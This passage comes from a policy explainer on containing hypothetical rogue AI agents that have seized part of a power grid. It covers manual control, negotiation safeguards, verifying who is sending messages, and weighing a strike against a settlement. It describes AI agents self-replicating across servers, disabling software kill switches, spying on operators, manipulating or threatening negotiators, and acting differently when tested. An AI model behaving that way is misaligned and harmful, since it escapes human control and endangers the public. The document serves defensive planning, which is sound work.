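The players in RAND's exercises wanted to unplug the most vulnerable infrastructure but didn't know what it was, so they fell back on the Department of Homeland Security's general list of critical sectors. For a targeted shutdown, the companies that make and run the equipment, some of them abroad, would also need to cooperate. Some players suggested building physical switches into machines, because agents that had compromised a machine might disable a switch that relied on software.

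In the grid case, the operator would need a list of the breakers that crews can work by hand, the hospitals each one supplies and how long those hospitals' generators would last. This list would be very hard to compile during the crisis. Gruetzemacher argues that officials are more willing to authorise a shutdown if they know people could cope with it, so backup power and stocks of food and medicine also make containment easier.

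Engineers should plan the switch to manual control of the grid on phones or computers that have never been connected to the compromised network. Players in one exercise pointed out that the agents would probably have compromised much of the world's telecommunications, and agents inside the grid operator's network could read its email. If they learned of the plan, they might cut the power before the switch was complete.

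Investigators should copy the compromised servers before wiping them. The players wanted to capture versions of the AI so that specialists could study it. Researchers could also test how a captured copy of the agents responds to threats and offers, which might be the fastest way to learn about a silent opponent's motives. However, the copy might recognise the test and behave differently, and its memories could differ from those of the agents still at large.

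The evidence for manual control and isolation is better than for most of the other steps, because they can work without the agents' cooperation. But nobody has tested them against AI agents that already have access to a power grid.

### What should other states be told?

Other governments may misread what they see. If the United States isolated its military networks and began shutting down servers abroad, China might think it was preparing for war. If agents running on American computers broke into Chinese infrastructure, China might think the United States had ordered it. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who wrote that it is unclear how either government would assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way. The players in RAND's exercises also worried that hostile states would take advantage of the crisis,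 and wanted ways to deter them.

The United States and China have started to build a communication channel for AI incidents. They held their first dialogue on AI in September 2026 as part of their trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Later that month, during President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, they agreed to set up the channel and to hold another round of talks in November, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the same agreement included speeding up work on military crisis communications.

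The US-China channel was still largely undefined in mid-November. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that each side should be able to warn the other promptly about serious incidents involving its models. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that officials have not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. An investor commenting on the plan asked whether an "incident" would include a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash. If each side must warn only about its own models, the channel might not cover agents of unknown origin.

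The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. President Trump then announced that they would set up "joint guardrails" on AI, but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he did not say what these would be or when the two sides would negotiate them. Bessent said the presidents had also agreed that a human must always be involved in major military decisions. This could reduce the danger that automated forces would respond to an AI incident before officials understood it. However, VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement released after the talks includes the agreement.

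The two governments scheduled the next round of their AI dialogue for 27 November, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. The only known results from November therefore come from the Shenzhen summit, which produced a spoken understanding about military decisions and a promise of guardrails. Neither establishes who would answer a call about the grid case.

Even with a working channel between governments, a denial alone would not be believable, because a government that had ordered the attack would also blame AI agents. An innocent government could support its denial with evidence that the other side could check, such as the addresses of the agents' servers and samples of their code. Sharing it might reveal weaknesses in the government's own networks, so officials should decide before a crisis what they are willing to share. Both sides would also need a way to confirm that messages were genuine,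 because hostile agents could use the channel to impersonate a government.

There is little direct evidence that a crisis line between rival governments would help in an AI crisis. All four groups in RAND's exercises wanted one, and rivals have used such lines in other emergencies, but the American and Chinese governments are not known to have used theirs during an AI incident.

### Should the government open a channel to the agents?

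Talking may give the agents time to grow stronger. Suppose the agents have 20 servers that investigators haven't found. If the agents rent three more each day and investigators find five, none will remain hidden after ten days of talks. If the agents rent seven a day, 40 will be hidden. Delay therefore helps the government only if it finds servers faster than the agents add them, and it may not know how many they are adding.

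The government should not agree to stop searching in return for talks unless it gets something it can verify. A bare promise by the agents to stop copying themselves would not be enough. The government could keep protecting the grid and searching during talks, although the agents might end the talks if they noticed.

The agents could also manipulate the people they talk to. The Institute for Security and Technology finds evidence that AI systems can identify vulnerable users and target them with manipulative strategies. The agents could offer a frightened official a private deal, threaten a negotiator's family or play one agency off against another. They could also bypass the negotiators and contact journalists or the grid operator's staff.

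Police forces commonly keep negotiators separate from the commander who decides whether to use force. A government could go further by having at least two negotiators read every message and giving the officials who decide only a short summary of the demands, which would expose those officials to less persuasion. The negotiators could use plain text on a computer connected to nothing else, so that a message could not carry harmful software into government networks. The operator's staff would need instructions to report any message they received. These precautions are untested against a persuasive AI system, and the summaries might leave out something important.

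Refusing to reply to the agents also carries risks. They may think the government has not understood their threat, and may cut the power to one district to demonstrate it. They may also take silence as a sign that an attack is coming and act first. The government would not learn whether the agents wanted something easy to grant, such as a few more days to finish a task, or something it could never give. It would also have no way to assure them that it will not carry out its own threats if they comply, and without that assurance they have little reason to comply.

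A government can listen to the agents without replying, but it could also reply without negotiating. It could acknowledge the message, ask what the agents want and state what it would do if they cut the power, without offering them anything. The government would lose little by doing this, and the reply might keep the agents from acting out of uncertainty. It would still give them some information, such as which officials were involved and how quickly they worked.

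If the agents sent no messages, as in the RAND scenario, the government could publish a notice on sites the agents were likely to read and leave signed messages on servers they were using. No experiment shows whether agents at large would notice or believe such messages. The government could first test different versions on a captured copy, but it should not delay protecting the grid while waiting for a reply.

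On balance, a government should keep a narrow channel open to the agents rather than stay silent, as long as it can continue protecting the grid and searching for servers. If the agents are spreading faster than investigators can find them, a long conversation is dangerous, and officials should privately set a time limit for it. The evidence for talking comes from human kidnappings, where negotiators have often succeeded in poor conditions, and there is no comparable record for AI agents.

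### Who is on the other end?

Once the threat became public, hoaxers and criminals would probably claim to be the agents. The negotiators could ask a sender to do something harmless that requires real access, such as changing a setting on disused equipment at a time the government chose. If the setting changed as requested, the sender probably had access or was in contact with someone who did, but the government still would not know whether the sender was an AI system or a person.

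Negotiators could ask for a digital signature on every message so that they can recognise the same sender later. Copies of an agent could share the secret key that creates the signature, so a valid signature would not show that only one of them was speaking.

The hardest question is whether the sender can commit the other agents. To test this, the negotiators could ask for all the agents' activity on the grid's control system to stop for ten minutes. Suppose engineers can see 40 connections that belong to the agents, and 38 of them go quiet. The sender then has influence over most of the group, but either of the remaining two connections might be enough to cut the power. Even if all 40 went quiet, the engineers might have missed others.

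These tests are proposals, and no government is known to have used them on hostile AI agents. Players in the RAND exercises could not try them because the agents in the scenario never communicated. Future exercises could have a person or a model speak for the AI, and could include false messages for the players to identify.

### A small exchange that either side can undo

The government needs to know whether the agents respond to offers. It could test this by offering to leave one group of servers running for a day if the agents give up control of one substation for that day. The government could switch those servers off if the agents broke the agreement, and the agents would still have access to most of the grid if the government broke it. A strict no-concessions policy would rule this out, so the government would have to decide whether to allow such trials before proposing one.

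Suppose officials think there is a 50 per cent chance that the agents respond to offers. If the agents do respond to offers, they have a 90 per cent chance of giving up the substation. If they don't, they still have a 20 per cent chance of appearing to give it up, perhaps because they have moved on to another target. If the agents give up the substation, the chance that they respond to offers rises to 0.45/(0.45 + 0.10), or about 82 per cent. A second success under the same conditions would raise it to about 95 per cent.

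The exchange would test whether the agents respond to incentives, but officials could not infer from it whether the agents would keep a larger agreement. Agents that planned to break a later promise would also give up the substation, since they would lose little and gain trust. Payne's simulated crises support this. The government should therefore rely on other safeguards for anything it cannot take back.

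A day of computing time can be enough for agents to copy themselves elsewhere, so even this exchange isn't fully reversible. The government could choose servers it can monitor and restrict the servers' internet access, provided it tells the agents about these limits. No direct evidence from a crisis supports this step. The nearest evidence is the experiment with Claude 3 Opus, in which researchers kept a promise to a model under its developer's control.

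### Settling or striking

The government may eventually have to choose between a settlement and an attempt to remove the agents by force. Let f be the chance that a strike on the servers finds every copy that could cut the power, S the disruption it causes, and B the harm from the blackout that follows if it fails. Let K be the cost of a settlement, including any further demands it encourages. Striking is better if

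S + (1 − f)B < K.

Suppose S is 5, B is 100 and K is 30. The government should strike only if it is more than 75 per cent confident of finding every such copy. If crews could restore power quickly enough to reduce B to 20, the loss from a strike would be at most 25, so striking would be better than settling even if the strike was certain to miss some copies. In practice, the government would not know any of these values precisely. K is especially uncertain because a settlement might fail or help the agents grow stronger.

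Waiting may be better than striking or settling early. If investigators are finding servers quickly and engineers are making progress with manual control, both f and the value of refusing are rising. If the agents are spreading, f may be falling, and an early strike or settlement becomes more attractive. Officials should therefore update these estimates every day.

A strike can also start small. Gruetzemacher's steps for an adversarial incident begin with isolating particular systems, then move to splitting up networks, denying the AI computing power and coordinating with other countries. The final step is to shut down critical infrastructure, including power, and accept catastrophic damage to prevent something worse. In the grid case, that would mean causing the blackout the government was trying to prevent, so it would make sense only if the agents threatened much more than the grid.

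Gruetzemacher warns that stopping the agents is only the first part of the work. A contained system may leave dormant copies on other devices and restart when people relax their controls. The government would have to find and remove those copies before reconnecting the grid, and it might never be certain it had found them all. The same problem would follow a settlement in which the agents promised to leave. In either case, crews might have to keep the most important breakers under manual control for months after the last known agent stopped running.
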